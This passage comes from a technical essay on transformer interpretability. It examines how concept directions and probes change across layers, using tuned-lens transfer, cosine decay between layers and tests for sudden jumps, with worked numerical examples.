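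The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2, where the predictions approached the final one layer by layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it failed on several other models. In their example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced no sensible predictions before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction was often the token the model had just read.

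Their alternative, the tuned lens, transforms the activation before the output step:

lens(x) = output(Ax + b).

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. The vector corrects an offset in the activations, and the matrix corrects changes in the directions that the output step needs. Belrose and colleagues trained A and b to make the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible.

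They then applied each layer's lens to other layers. Let L(i, j) be the loss when the lens trained at layer i receives activations from layer j. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the lens gives to the correct next token. The transfer penalty from layer i to layer j is

L(i, j) − L(i, i).

The penalty is zero when the training and test layers are the same. With natural logarithms, a penalty of 0.1 means the lens typically gives the correct token about 10% less probability than at the layer it was trained on.

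In Pythia 12B, the largest of a family of open models, the transfer penalties were low overall and lowest between nearby layers. Belrose and colleagues also measured how similar the covariance matrices of the activations were for each pair of layers. The more similar the matrices, the lower the penalty tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.78. But covariance similarity also declines with distance, so the correlation alone doesn't show that changes in covariance cause the penalties.

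The penalties depended on whether a lens was moved to an earlier or a later layer. From about layer 4 onwards, two of Pythia's coordinates vary far more than the others. Lenses trained on layers with these outliers and tested on earlier layers without them had higher penalties than lenses trained on the earlier layers and tested on the later ones.

A tuned lens is trained to predict the next token, not to detect a labelled concept, so these results give little evidence about any single direction. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and the direction for truth, for instance, could turn sharply between two layers with almost no effect on that average. Training may also have kept the lenses similar, because every matrix A started as the identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged, and training lasted only 250 steps.

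### Why transfer is often better towards later layers

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), probe accuracy fell smoothly as the layers grew further apart. Non-linear probes transferred to more distant layers than linear ones did, and probes did better on later layers than on earlier ones.

Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, found the same asymmetry in six transformers that work on tables instead of text. Given a table in which some rows have labels, such as whether a bank's customer left, these models predict the labels of the other rows. Balef and colleagues fitted logistic-regression probes for these labels at each layer and tested them at the other layers, using 49 datasets with two classes. To varying degrees, the probes transferred better to later layers than to earlier ones. The pattern also held for datasets with more than two classes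 and for numerical labels, though for numerical labels they used random forests, which are non-linear, instead of linear probes.

Balef and colleagues suggest that this happens because each layer adds new features and preserves the old ones. For example, suppose the label is +1 or −1, and an early layer writes a rough estimate of it into the first coordinate, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. At this point, the second coordinate contains only slight random variation. A later layer then computes part of the noise, subtracts it, and writes a cleaner estimate into the second coordinate, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, leaving the first coordinate unchanged.

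At the early layer, the best probe has weights (1, 0). The class averages are 2 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so s, as defined in the previous section, is 2 and the AUROC is 0.92. The first coordinate doesn't change, so this probe also scores 0.92 at the later layer.

The best probe at the later layer has weights (0, 1), because the rough estimate adds only noise to the cleaner one. Its s is 4 and its native AUROC is above 0.99. At the early layer, its AUROC is 0.5 because the coordinate it uses doesn't contain any information about the label yet. The two probes are at right angles, but the early one transfers well and the late one doesn't transfer at all. A table of cosines can't show this difference because cosine similarity is symmetric.

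The late probe fails here because it gives the early component no weight. Suppose instead that the later layer adds independent evidence, making the second coordinate equal to twice the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best late probe then uses both coordinates, with weights (1, 2). Its AUROC at the early layer depends on where the noise in the second coordinate comes from. If the noise arrives with the new evidence, the second coordinate is zero at the early layer, and the late probe scores 0.92 there, the same as the native probe. If the noise is unrelated content that the early layer already holds in that coordinate, the late probe picks it up and its AUROC falls to 0.74.

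Pythia's outlier coordinates could work in a similar way. A lens trained at a layer where they are present may depend on them, and would then give worse predictions at a layer where they are missing.

If a probe trained on a late layer relies on a component that is not yet present in earlier layers, its accuracy on those layers can fall to chance but not below it. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) found below-chance transfer from late to early layers for word order in Greek, using probes on summary statistics of the activations. A missing component alone does not explain that result.

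Nor does an early component guarantee good transfer to later layers just by staying in place. Later layers can add unrelated content along the direction that an early probe reads. If this content has k times the variance of the probe's original scores, the correlation with the label falls from r to

r / √(1 + k).

With k = 3, a correlation of 0.6 drops to 0.3, even though the early component is fully intact. This may be happening to Gemma's early preference probes in the late layers, or a later layer might have erased the component. The published scores are compatible with either explanation.

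The example assumes a plain running sum, but four of the six models in the table rescale the whole vector after each addition. Those four models have to learn to preserve old features, because their design doesn't do so automatically.

### Are later layers simply easier to read?

A simpler explanation for the asymmetry is that almost any probe scores higher on later layers, because the classes are further apart there. Balef and colleagues found signs of this when they compared pairs of row vectors in their models. The gap between same-class pairs and different-class pairs generally grew with depth.

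Suppose that a concept has the same direction at every layer and only becomes stronger. The class averages are −0.5 and 0.5 at an early layer and −1.5 and 1.5 at a late layer, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 at both. The two probes are identical, but the early probe has an AUC of 0.98 at the late layer, while the late probe has an AUC of 0.76 at the early one. Someone who saw only these two scores might wrongly conclude that the late probe depends on features that the early layer lacks.

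Dividing by the native score at the test layer removes this effect. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so it is best to subtract 0.5 from both scores first:

normalised transfer = (transfer AUROC − 0.5) / (native AUROC at the test layer − 0.5).

A value of 1 means that the transferred probe does as well as the test layer's own probe, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Here are the results for the network that adds a cleaner estimate and for the one in which a single component grows:

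| What changes between the layers | Probe | AUROC at the other layer | Native AUROC there | Normalised transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later layer adds a cleaner estimate | Early | 0.921 | 0.998 | 0.85 |
| | Late | 0.500 | 0.921 | 0.00 |
| One component grows | Early | 0.983 | 0.983 | 1.00 |
| | Late | 0.760 | 0.760 | 1.00 |

The asymmetry disappears when the concept only grows stronger, but remains when the later layer writes it along a new direction.

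Chance is 0 for a correlation, so the transferred score can be divided directly by the native score at the same layer. In Gemma, the native r at layer 2 is about 0.6. A late probe that reached 0.5 there would recover five-sixths of the layer-2 probe's score, even though its own native score is about 0.8.

The tuned lens penalty uses the other baseline, the loss at the training layer, which can hide a poor match. Suppose the lens from layer 10 has a loss of 4.0 at its own layer and 3.6 at layer 20, where the native lens has a loss of 2.8. The transfer penalty is −0.4, as if moving the lens had improved it, even though its loss at layer 20 is 0.8 higher than the native lens's.

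Belrose and colleagues found that later layers generally give better next-token predictions, so the penalty tends to be lower for transfer to later layers even if the lenses match equally well in both directions. The asymmetry they observed in Pythia has the same sign, since the layers without outliers are the earliest ones. Some of it may therefore come from the choice of baseline rather than the outliers.

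Normalised values are unreliable when the native AUROC is near chance. If the native AUROC is 0.55, an error of 0.02 in the transfer score changes the normalised value by 0.4, so it is best to leave out layers where the concept is barely readable.

AUROC also flattens out near 1, which can create an asymmetry even after normalising. In the example network where the second coordinate adds independent evidence and its noise was present from the start, the normalised transfer is 0.84 for the early probe and 0.56 for the late one. Measured by s, however, each probe reaches 45% of the native probe's value at the other layer (2 out of 4.47 for the early probe, and 0.89 out of 2 for the late one). For bell-shaped scores, inverting the previous section's formula gives s = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC), so one can compare values of s instead.

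Dividing by the test layer's native score also does not correct for a badly estimated probe. In the invented transfer matrix of the first section, normalising turns the layer-4 probe's 0.61 at layer 12 into 0.28, and the layer-12 probe's 0.66 at layer 4 into 0.80, so transfer to the earlier layer now looks much better. That could reflect a real difference in what the probes detect, but a weak signal at layer 4 would also make the probe trained there noisier, as in the simulations of King and Dehaene. If noise was the problem, refitting the layer-4 probe on more examples should raise its score at layer 12.

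We can also avoid most of these corrections by comparing layers with nearly equal native scores. For Gemma's preference probes, native r is almost flat from layer 26 to layer 35 and declines slowly after that. Later layers in this range are no easier to read than earlier ones, so if probes still did better on later layers, ease of reading could not be the reason.

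## How far does a concept's direction turn from layer to layer?

In published measurements, a concept's direction turns by roughly 15 to 45 degrees from one layer to the next, and by 60 to 90 degrees over eight or more layers. The results vary widely even though most come from difference-in-means directions. Some directions are almost perpendicular to their original orientation after eight layers, while one keeps a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 with its original orientation over as many as sixteen.

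### Neighbouring layers

Gangloff took the most fine-grained measurements, following 201 mathematical concepts through four models with 28 to 64 layers. Half the concepts are structures such as groups, rings and trees, and the rest are proof techniques, constructions, properties, theorems and particular objects such as the integers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 90 short texts using each concept, varying the difficulty and style. It was told not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts did. Removing texts that did not really use their concept left 35 to 90 for each.

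Let μ(c) be the mean activation at the last token of the texts about concept c, and let μ̄ be the average of these means over all the concepts. The centred vector of the concept is

v(c) = μ(c) − μ̄.

Centring matters here because all the texts are about mathematics. With centring, the average cosine between the vectors of different concepts is zero. When Gangloff instead subtracted the mean activation on generic mathematical texts, the average was 0.68 to 0.79, depending on the model. Each vector then consisted mostly of something all the concepts shared.

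Gangloff measured a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90 between a concept's centred vectors at adjacent layers, an angle of 26 to 28 degrees. As the layers get farther apart, the cosine decays over about 10 to 11 layers. Gangloff doesn't define the end of this decay, but the figures fit the usual convention of an exponential falling to 1/e (0.37). Falling that far in 10.5 layers means losing 9% per layer, close to the measured 10 to 12%.

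Gangloff also compared concept directions between layers on a held-out quarter of the concepts, as the baseline for a fitted map between layers. Without the map, the cosines were 0.87 to 0.96 for adjacent layers (30 to 16 degrees) and 0.58 to 0.79 for layers four apart (55 to 38 degrees). These ranges cover all four models, so the lowest cosines at the two distances may come from different models. Directions computed from randomly chosen texts turned at the same rate as the concept directions, so the angles may reflect the activation space as a whole rather than anything particular to mathematics.

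### Turning in a plane or into new dimensions

If a concept's direction turns by 30 degrees per layer, always the same way in the same plane, then after four layers it is 120 degrees from where it started. More generally, if it turns this way by θ per layer, the cosine between the original direction and the direction k layers later is cos(kθ), which eventually becomes negative. If the plane of rotation changes between layers, the total turn can be smaller than the sum of the individual turns.

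In thousands of dimensions, a direction can also turn into a new dimension each time:

u(l+1) = cos θ · u(l) + sin θ · n,

where n is perpendicular to all the earlier directions. Only the first term overlaps with them, so each layer multiplies the cosine by cos θ. After k layers it is (cos θ)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative.

The two pictures give very different predictions for Gangloff's models:

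| Cosine between adjacent layers | Four layers apart, one plane | Four layers apart, new dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | −0.47 | 0.57 |
| 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.85 |

The measured values four layers apart range from 0.58 to 0.79. Steady turning in one plane can give at most 0.42, so it can't explain these values, however the ends of the ranges pair up between models. The measured range falls entirely within the range predicted if the direction turns into new dimensions.

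This result is unsurprising because the residual stream is a running sum. Averaging is linear, so the class-mean difference at layer l equals the one at layer l−1 plus the class-mean difference in whatever layer l adds. If each addition is perpendicular to the original difference and to all earlier additions, the total grows longer and turns away from the original difference without losing any of it. In that case, a cosine of 0.89 between adjacent layers means that each layer adds a vector about half as long as the existing difference. Over four layers, the total grows by a factor of 1.6 and its cosine with the original falls to 0.63.

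If the direction turned in one plane, later layers would have to remove the original component and then write its opposite to reach a cosine of −0.47. Real additions are not exactly perpendicular, since Patrawala and colleagues found that a layer often partly cancels what the previous one added. But Gangloff's figures suggest little systematic reversal over four layers.

Average cosines over short distances cannot separate steady turning into new dimensions from occasional large turns in a plane, because the comparison with turning in a plane assumes steps of equal size. Suppose that a direction stays fixed for three steps, turns by 61 degrees at the fourth, and repeats this pattern. The cosine between adjacent layers averages 0.87. Layers four apart always have exactly one turn between them, so their cosine is 0.48 instead of the −0.47 that equal steps would give. If the average between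 adjacent layers is 0.96, the same pattern gives 0.84. The range from 0.48 to 0.84 also contains everything Gangloff measured.

### Eight layers and more

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared directions from layers that are farther apart. They mainly wanted to know whether adding the same direction to a model's activations changes both the appetite for risk it reports and the risk it takes in simple games. They used nine methods to find risk-taking directions. Some compared activations under opposite instructions, such as to take maximum risks or to be extremely cautious in a card game. Others used descriptions of a risk-seeking person, broad personality profiles, or the model's own choices in the games.

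Each direction was fitted at every second layer in the middle part of four chat models with 28 to 34 layers. Two layers apart, the absolute cosine between two versions of the same direction was about 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of about 60 degrees. Eight layers apart, the cosine was close to the level expected for random directions. This pattern appeared in all four models and in every family of methods, with one exception.

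These figures are also hard to reconcile with steady turning in one plane. Sixty degrees over two layers would be 30 degrees per layer, so the direction would reverse after six layers, giving an absolute cosine of 1. At eight layers the absolute cosine would be 0.5, far above the random floor. If the direction instead turns into new dimensions, a cosine of 0.5 over two layers corresponds to 0.71 per layer, or 45 degrees. The cosine over eight layers would then be 0.06, which is much closer to what Kocielnik and colleagues found.

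The exception is a direction based on personas. The researchers told the model to be either bold or cautious and averaged its activations over its own responses. The resulting directions still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 between layers 14 to 16 apart. Only eight pairs of layers across the four models are that far apart, so the exact level is uncertain, but the contrast with the other methods is large. The cosine would level off near 0.45 if a fixed component made up 45% of the direction's squared length while the rest kept changing.

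Kocielnik and colleagues also warn that how similar two different directions appear depends on whether one compares them before or after averaging over layers. One can compute the cosine between them at each layer and average the cosines, or average each direction over the layers and compute a single cosine. In their data, the two results differed by a factor of about eight. They recommend comparing directions within each layer first, because averaging directions over layers mixes vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another.

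But rotation alone doesn't explain such a large difference. Suppose two directions have a cosine of 0.6 at every layer, and each moves into entirely new dimensions from one layer to the next. Their averages over the layers also have a cosine of 0.6, because the dot product and the squared lengths shrink by the same factor. If the cosine is instead 0.6 at half of the layers and −0.6 at the other half, the averages have a cosine of 0, while the mean absolute cosine is still 0.6. Changes of sign may therefore account for part of the factor of eight. Comparing within layers is still safer, but reporting signed cosines as well would show whether the relationship reverses.

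### From the start of a segment to its end

The largest survey, Henry's *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), covers 29 models, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and 17 concepts such as sentiment, negation and urgency. Nearly every concept has 250 pairs of passages. The two passages in a pair share a topic, but only one is meant to express the concept. The concept's direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token.

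Instead of comparing layers a fixed distance apart, Henry first divides each network into segments. A separation score measures the distance between the two class means relative to the spread within each class. The score usually rises and falls several times with depth, and the low points between its peaks form the boundaries. Henry calls each segment a concept allocation zone. Together the segments cover the whole network, with an average of 2.21 for each combination of concept and model. The entry-exit cosine compares the directions at the first and last layers of a segment:

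entry-exit cosine = |u(start) · u(end)|.

The mean absolute cosine over the 493 combinations was 0.285, which corresponds to 73 degrees. It was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the combinations and below 0.1, or nearly perpendicular, in 15.4%. Because Henry takes absolute values, a turn of 107 degrees also counts as 73. Henry justifies this by the arbitrary choice of which class to call positive, but that choice is the same at both ends of a segment, so it doesn't affect the cosine's sign.

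The direction turned substantially in every model. The mean entry-exit cosine ranged from 0.10 in GPT-2 (84 degrees) to 0.49 in Qwen2.5-3B (61 degrees), with no clear trend by size. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the cosine rose from 0.40 in the smallest model to 0.49 in the 3-billion-parameter one, then fell to 0.33 in the largest. Apparent differences between model families can also be unreliable. The first version of the paper reported that directions turned unusually little in Meta's OPT models, but the second version withdrew this claim because they turned slightly more than average in all five.

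These values depend heavily on segment length. Segments with more layers tend to have a lower entry-exit cosine (r = −0.53), so cutting the network into shorter segments would reduce the measured turning without any change in the models. Henry averages the segments for each concept and model before taking the overall mean. Weighting every segment equally instead raises the mean cosine from 0.285 to 0.342.

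Segment length also explains much of the apparent disagreement with Gangloff. The models in Henry's survey have about 28 layers on average, and a typical segment spans about a dozen of them, or 11 steps. Gangloff's cosine of 0.89 per layer, multiplied over 11 steps, gives 0.28. Angles of 27 degrees between neighbouring layers and 73 degrees across a segment can therefore describe much the same drift.

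The agreement may be partly accidental, because Henry also reports an average rotation of 0.295 per layer, where rotation means 1 minus the absolute cosine. If this is a plain average over steps, neighbouring layers have a typical cosine of about 0.7, much lower than in Gangloff's models and close to the 0.71 implied by Kocielnik and colleagues. If each step turned the direction into a new dimension, the cosine after eleven steps would be 0.02, far below 0.285. The gap may arise because the average weights every segment equally, so short segments with fast turning have a large influence, or because the directions contain a fixed component, as the persona direction seems to. Measuring cosines between layers at every distance, as in the risk-taking study, would help decide between these explanations.

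### How much of the turn is estimation noise?

The 73-degree angle between a concept's directions at the two ends of a segment is meaningful only if two estimates of the same direction differ by much less. Henry therefore measured split-half cosines in seven models from six families. They averaged 0.970, which corresponds to an angle of 14 degrees.

Henry acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair. The split-half test used the layer where the separation score peaks, while the entry-exit cosine depends on the first layer of a segment, where the concept is usually weaker and its direction noisier. Henry did not measure reliability at that first layer.

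Noise could explain the whole result only if the entry-layer estimate were almost pure noise. By the correction formula given earlier, a direction that had not moved would show a cosine of √(R₁R₂). The split-half cosine of 0.970 at the exit layer implies a full-sample reliability of 0.985. For noise alone to produce the observed cosine of 0.285, the reliability at the entry layer would have to be 0.08, which corresponds to a split-half cosine of about 0.04.

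Under a less extreme assumption, a split-half cosine of 0.5 at the entry layer, the corrected entry-exit cosine would be 0.35 and the angle would fall only slightly, from 73 to 69 degrees. Because both estimates use the same passages, shared errors may make the measured angle smaller than the true one.

The first segment of each network is the most doubtful. It starts at the first layer, where the last token's activation has had little opportunity to collect information about the passage. In Gangloff's experiments, which also used the last token, the concepts had an average AUROC of 0.65 to 0.67 after the first layer and 0.72 to 0.79 on the later plateau. A direction estimated that early may be noisy, or it may capture a different and more superficial contrast between the texts. Either could make the direction appear to turn further than it does. Since the segments cover the whole network,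 every concept has one segment that starts at the first layer, and those segments make up 45% of the total.

One model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, failed the split-half test even at the peak layer, where the two halves gave directions with a cosine of only 0.760 (an angle of 41 degrees). Henry uses the split-half formula given earlier, with q = c/n for n pairs. The fitted c is about 49 for Gemma-2-2B and 3.3 for GPT-2, so Gemma would need roughly 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 to get equally stable directions. Its contrasts between paired passages spread over many more dimensions, which makes their mean harder to estimate. A linear classifier could still separate the classes well, so an unstable direction doesn't imply that the concept is missing.

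### Why the measurements differ

All three studies mainly use differences in means, so the choice between class means and regression weights doesn't explain the gap between the risk-taking study and the other two. One method in the risk-taking study instead fitted a logistic probe to the model's own choices in the card game, and its direction also changed quickly with distance between layers.

There is also some earlier evidence of turning from a method that doesn't choose directions by how well they separate two classes. Fabien Roger looked for a gender direction in GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, using pairs of sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". Let x_A and x_B be the activations for the two sentences at one layer, and let d be a direction of length 1. Roger replaced the part of x_B along d with the corresponding part of x_A:

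x_B + (d · x_A − d · x_B) d.

The rest of the network continued from this altered activation. If d captured everything relevant about gender, the model's next-word predictions for the "his" sentence would match those for the "her" sentence. Roger used gradient descent to find the direction that came closest to producing this match, and called the method causal direction extraction. Ordinary probe weights did badly on the same test.

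Roger fitted a direction separately at each of five layers. Directions about 15 layers apart had a cosine below 0.5, which means an angle of more than 60 degrees. The gender direction seemed to "evolve continuously" over the network, but five layers are too few to distinguish a smooth path from several jumps. At Gangloff's rate, the cosine after 15 layers would be 0.17, so an upper limit of 0.5 is consistent with that rate but also with much slower turning.

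The method has worked less well than Roger first hoped. It did much worse on ordinary web text with names and pronouns swapped, where mean differences still worked reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks. Roger's experiment still suggests that directions chosen for their effect on the output can also turn from layer to layer, but its exact angles deserve less weight than those from the larger studies.

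#### Which token the direction comes from

Token position could explain why the persona direction is so stable. Gangloff found that the input vector of the last token alone could not identify a text's concept (AUROC 0.49 to 0.50), possibly because many texts end the same way, for instance with a full stop. The average of the input vectors over all the tokens in a text reached 0.90 to 0.91, because it reflects the text's vocabulary.

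A direction computed from the last token depends on what attention brings to that position at each layer. A direction averaged over many tokens can contain a large component that is present before the first layer, and the residual stream can carry it through the network. The persona direction is averaged over whole responses, and bold and cautious responses probably use different words, which would explain the fixed component that its cosines suggest.

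This explanation remains a hypothesis, because the persona method also uses different texts from the other methods. One could test it by computing directions from the last token and from the average over all tokens of the same texts, then comparing how quickly each turns from layer to layer.

#### Centring and the choice of contrast

Subtracting a different baseline can change how much a direction appears to turn. Suppose that 75% of a vector's squared length comes from a component shared by all the concepts, and 25% from a component of its own, and that the two are perpendicular. Between two layers, let the shared component have a cosine of 0.9 and the concept's own component a cosine of 0.6. The cosine for the whole vector is then

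0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.825.

Without centring, the direction appears to turn by 34 degrees, although the concept-specific component turns by 53. If the shared component turned faster than the concept-specific one, centring would make the direction look more stable instead. Gangloff compared centred and uncentred vectors at one layer but did not report how quickly the uncentred ones turn from layer to layer.

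Henry and Kocielnik et al. mostly compare two opposing sets of texts, which removes whatever both sets share. Centring has a similar purpose but gives a different kind of direction. Subtracting the average over 201 mathematical concepts leaves a vector for the subject of a text, whereas subtracting cautious instructions from bold ones leaves a vector for a disposition. The contrast also varies within Henry's survey, where human reviewers found that many of the negative passages for moral valence, causation and deception expressed the opposite of the concept instead of leaving it out.

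#### Amount of data

The risk-taking directions were computed from small samples. For the direct command to take or avoid risk, Kocielnik and colleagues used one instruction for each side and recorded activations in eight rounds of the card game. For another method, they used four statements of intention over the same eight rounds. For the personality profiles, they combined 15 phrases on each side with 16 short neutral texts. Many of these activations come from slight variations of a few prompts, so the directions may reflect the prompts' wording as well as the concept.

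Small samples do not obviously explain the fast decay, though. The directions at all layers come from the same prompts, so the resulting errors usually raise the cosine between them. They would lower it only if prompt-specific content changed even faster than the concept did. In Gangloff's models, directions from random texts turned at the same rate as concept directions, so the choice of texts probably had little effect on the measured rate. The risk-taking study would need a similar control, because its prompts and token positions are different.

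#### The concept and the model

How far a direction turns also depends on the concept. In Henry's survey, the directions for formality and credibility turned least within their segments, although the mean entry-exit cosine was well below 0.5 for all 17 concepts. Differences in segment length could explain some of this variation.

Comparing two studies suggests that the task or the texts also affect how far a direction turns. Henry and Kocielnik et al. both tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, mostly with differences in means at the last token. Henry compared directions at the entry and exit of segments that vary in length but often span more than eight layers, and found mean cosines of 0.205 for Llama and 0.351 for Qwen. The risk-taking directions in Kocielnik et al. were already close to the random floor at a distance of eight layers. Model size and estimator are therefore unlikely to be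 the main reasons for the difference.

But Henry used the base models and passages of ordinary prose, while Kocielnik and colleagues used the chat versions and mostly read activations after instructions or descriptions of a person. A chat model prepares its response at the last token before an answer, so the information there may change more quickly from layer to layer than at the end of a passage. Running both sets of texts through the same version of one model would separate the effect of the concept from the effects of chat training and prompt format.

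## Do directions turn smoothly, or jump at particular depths?

Concept directions turn faster at some depths than at others, but there is little evidence so far of sudden jumps. The total angle between early and late layers can't distinguish a smooth turn from a jump, because many small turns can add up to nearly the same angle as one large turn.

### What counts as a jump

A jump is a change of direction between two consecutive layers that is far larger than at neighbouring layers and larger than estimation error. Take two invented models with 40 layers each, and therefore 39 steps from one layer to the next. In one model, the adjacent-layer cosine is 0.95 at every step, an angle of 18 degrees. In the other, it is 0.99 (8 degrees) at 38 steps and 0.30 (73 degrees) at the step from layer 20 to layer 21. If every step turns the direction into a new dimension, the cosines multiply. The cosine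 between layers 1 and 40 is then

0.95³⁹ ≈ 0.14 for the steady drift, and 0.99³⁸ × 0.30 ≈ 0.20 for the jump.

These are angles of 82 and 78 degrees, a difference that estimation error could easily hide.

Researchers often show the cosines between all pairs of layers as a heat map, where blocks of layers with similar directions appear as bright squares. The model with a jump has two obvious blocks. A third invented model also has blocks, but its turn is spread over the five middle steps, where the adjacent-layer cosine is 0.79 (38 degrees), compared with 0.99 everywhere else. Blocks in a heat map therefore don't prove that there was a jump.

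| Model | Layer 1 with layer 40 | Average within each half | Average between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| One jump | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Five fast steps | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.29 |

The model with five fast steps has almost the same blocks as the model with a jump. Even the steady drift meets the definition of a block if we cut it in half, since layers in the same half are on average closer together and so more alike. A cut elsewhere would give a similar result, so a clustering method that must return two groups will always find blocks.

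Plotting the cosine between directions at adjacent layers against depth distinguishes the three models. The plot is flat for the steady drift, has one deep, narrow dip for the jump, and has a shallower, wider dip for the five fast steps. This requires a direction at every layer. In the study of preferences in Gemma-3-27B, for instance, the early and late groups of layers are at least twelve layers apart, so the difference between them doesn't show whether the change was sudden.

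We also need to know how much each cosine would vary with a different sample of texts. To estimate this, we can resample the available texts many times, refit the directions each time and record the range of cosines at each step. The lowest cosine in the profile needs a stricter test than the cosine at a step chosen in advance, because the lowest of 39 independent, equally noisy values will typically be about two standard deviations below the average by chance.

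A badly estimated direction at one layer can also look like a jump. Suppose noise in the estimate at layer 20 lowers its cosine with the directions at layers 19 and 21 to 0.5, while those two directions still have a cosine of about 0.98 with each other. If the direction had jumped between layers 19 and 20, layer 19 would normally differ from layer 21 as well.

### Where directions turn faster

Gangloff found that the cosines between layers form three blocks, with boundaries at about 25% and 70% of the depth in all four models. These boundaries fall near layers 7 and 20 in a 28-layer model, and near layers 16 and 45 in the 64-layer model. The agreement makes it unlikely that the boundaries are just noise, although the four models are not fully independent because one is a further-trained version of another.

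The blocks could come from jumps or from stretches of faster turning. The average adjacent-layer cosine of 0.88 to 0.90 is compatible with both. In a 28-layer model with an average of 0.89, for example, the cosine could drop to 0.30 at two steps if it averaged 0.94 over the other 25.

A plausible explanation for the boundary at 25% is that the concepts become easier to tell apart over roughly the first quarter of the network. The boundary at 70% is harder to explain, because the separation of the concepts and the similarities between them hardly change from the first quarter to the second-to-last layer.

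An older experiment also suggests that directions settle after the early layers. In *Comparing representation vectors between Llama 2 base and chat*, Nina Panickssery (2023) computed directions for behaviours such as sycophancy, power-seeking and myopia (a preference for short-term rewards) in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. Each direction was the average difference between activations at an answer that showed the behaviour and at one that did not. In both the base and the chat model, the directions changed more smoothly after about layer 11, a third of the way through. Panickssery suggested that the representation settles once the model has extracted the information needed to describe the abstract concept.

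Noise may also explain why the early layers are less regular. In these layers, the activation at an answer mostly reflects the answer's wording, such as the letter A or B. If each letter shows the behaviour equally often, this contribution cancels out and leaves a weak, noisy difference. The base and chat models had very similar directions in the earliest layers, with cosines near 1, but this doesn't rule out noise, because both directions came from the same questions and so shared much of the same sampling error.

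Panickssery also projected the directions from all layers onto the two axes along which they varied most. From about layer 8 onwards, the projected directions traced an inverted U that peaked around layer 11 or 12. Steady drift also produces this shape. In the invented model with a cosine of 0.95 at every step, the peak falls halfway through the network. The earlier peak in Llama 2 is therefore better explained by faster change in the early layers than by a jump at layer 11.

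The gender directions in Roger's GPT-J experiments seemed to change continuously. When a reader suggested repeating the experiments on a suite of models with 19 million to 13 billion parameters, Roger replied that there was no clear overall trend, but that larger models can have transitions between regions where the causal direction changes radically. Roger gave no angles, so it's unclear whether a transition takes one layer or several.

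When a direction is found by optimisation, a difference between two layers could come from the optimiser reaching different solutions. Roger noticed that one such method, RLACE, gave different directions when run repeatedly, while causal direction extraction was much more consistent. Researchers should therefore also rerun the method at a single layer and measure how much the direction varies.

Henry's survey provides evidence against large jumps. The maximum rotation per layer averaged 0.380 (a cosine of 0.62), compared with a cosine of about 0.7 for an average step. If the maximum is the largest single step for each concept and model, the largest step was typically only moderately bigger than an average one. Some concepts may have jumps to a cosine as low as 0.30, but they can't be typical.

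### Phases of computation

Several studies from 2026 divide the network into phases without following individual concepts. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At every layer, they identified the activation directions that the lens corrected most strongly, then compared the subspaces these directions span at adjacent layers.

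The similarity rose over the early layers, stayed nearly level through the middle and fell towards the end. On average, the boundaries between these phases were at 20% and 79% of the depth. Lombardo and colleagues smoothed each profile over several layers, which would blur a jump, and then looked for one bend in each half, so their procedure finds two boundaries even if the profile has no clear break. The evidence for the overall shape is stronger, because simple curves with a single peak fitted most of the profiles closely. This shape suggests that the speed of change varies gradually.

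In the Qwen models, the boundaries were not at fixed fractions of the depth either. The last phase had about the same number of layers at every model size, and the first grew by only about one layer for every nine that the model gained. Gangloff's boundaries, however, stayed near 25% and 70% of the depth in models with 28 to 64 layers. The two studies measured different things, so both results can be right, but they don't support a single set of depths at which everything changes.

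In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026), Pandey, Singh and Mahdid also describe three phases, based on the cosine between whole activations at adjacent layers. They used 150 short prompts and three small models. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the layers, but shuffling would also destroy any gradual trend, so this control doesn't show that the phases have sharp boundaries.

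The cosine between whole activations is also a poor measure of how far any one concept's direction turns. If a concept accounts for 1% of an activation's squared length, its direction can turn by 90 degrees while the cosine falls by only 0.01.

What a layer does can change suddenly without a sudden change in direction. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as which month comes four months after May. They shifted the activation at the starting month towards that of another month, one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's answer moved towards the new correct one. In a separate test, they shifted the activation at the last token towards its average on prompts that led to a different answer.

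Changing the starting month worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the last token worked mainly in the last third. The switch was sharp in all three models, and the same pattern appeared with days of the week and clock times. But the geometry of the activations changed more gradually.

Attention could explain the difference. Changing the starting month can affect the answer only while later layers still copy information from that token. After that, the intervention stops working, whether or not any direction has turned.

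### Word order in Greek

Zacharopoulos and colleagues conclude that a language model changes how it represents Greek word order around layer 22 of 32. Greek marks subjects and objects with case endings, so "Anna saw the dog" and "saw Anna the dog" are both grammatical and mean the same thing. The researchers generated pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject of a relative clause came before the verb, which is the canonical order, or after it.

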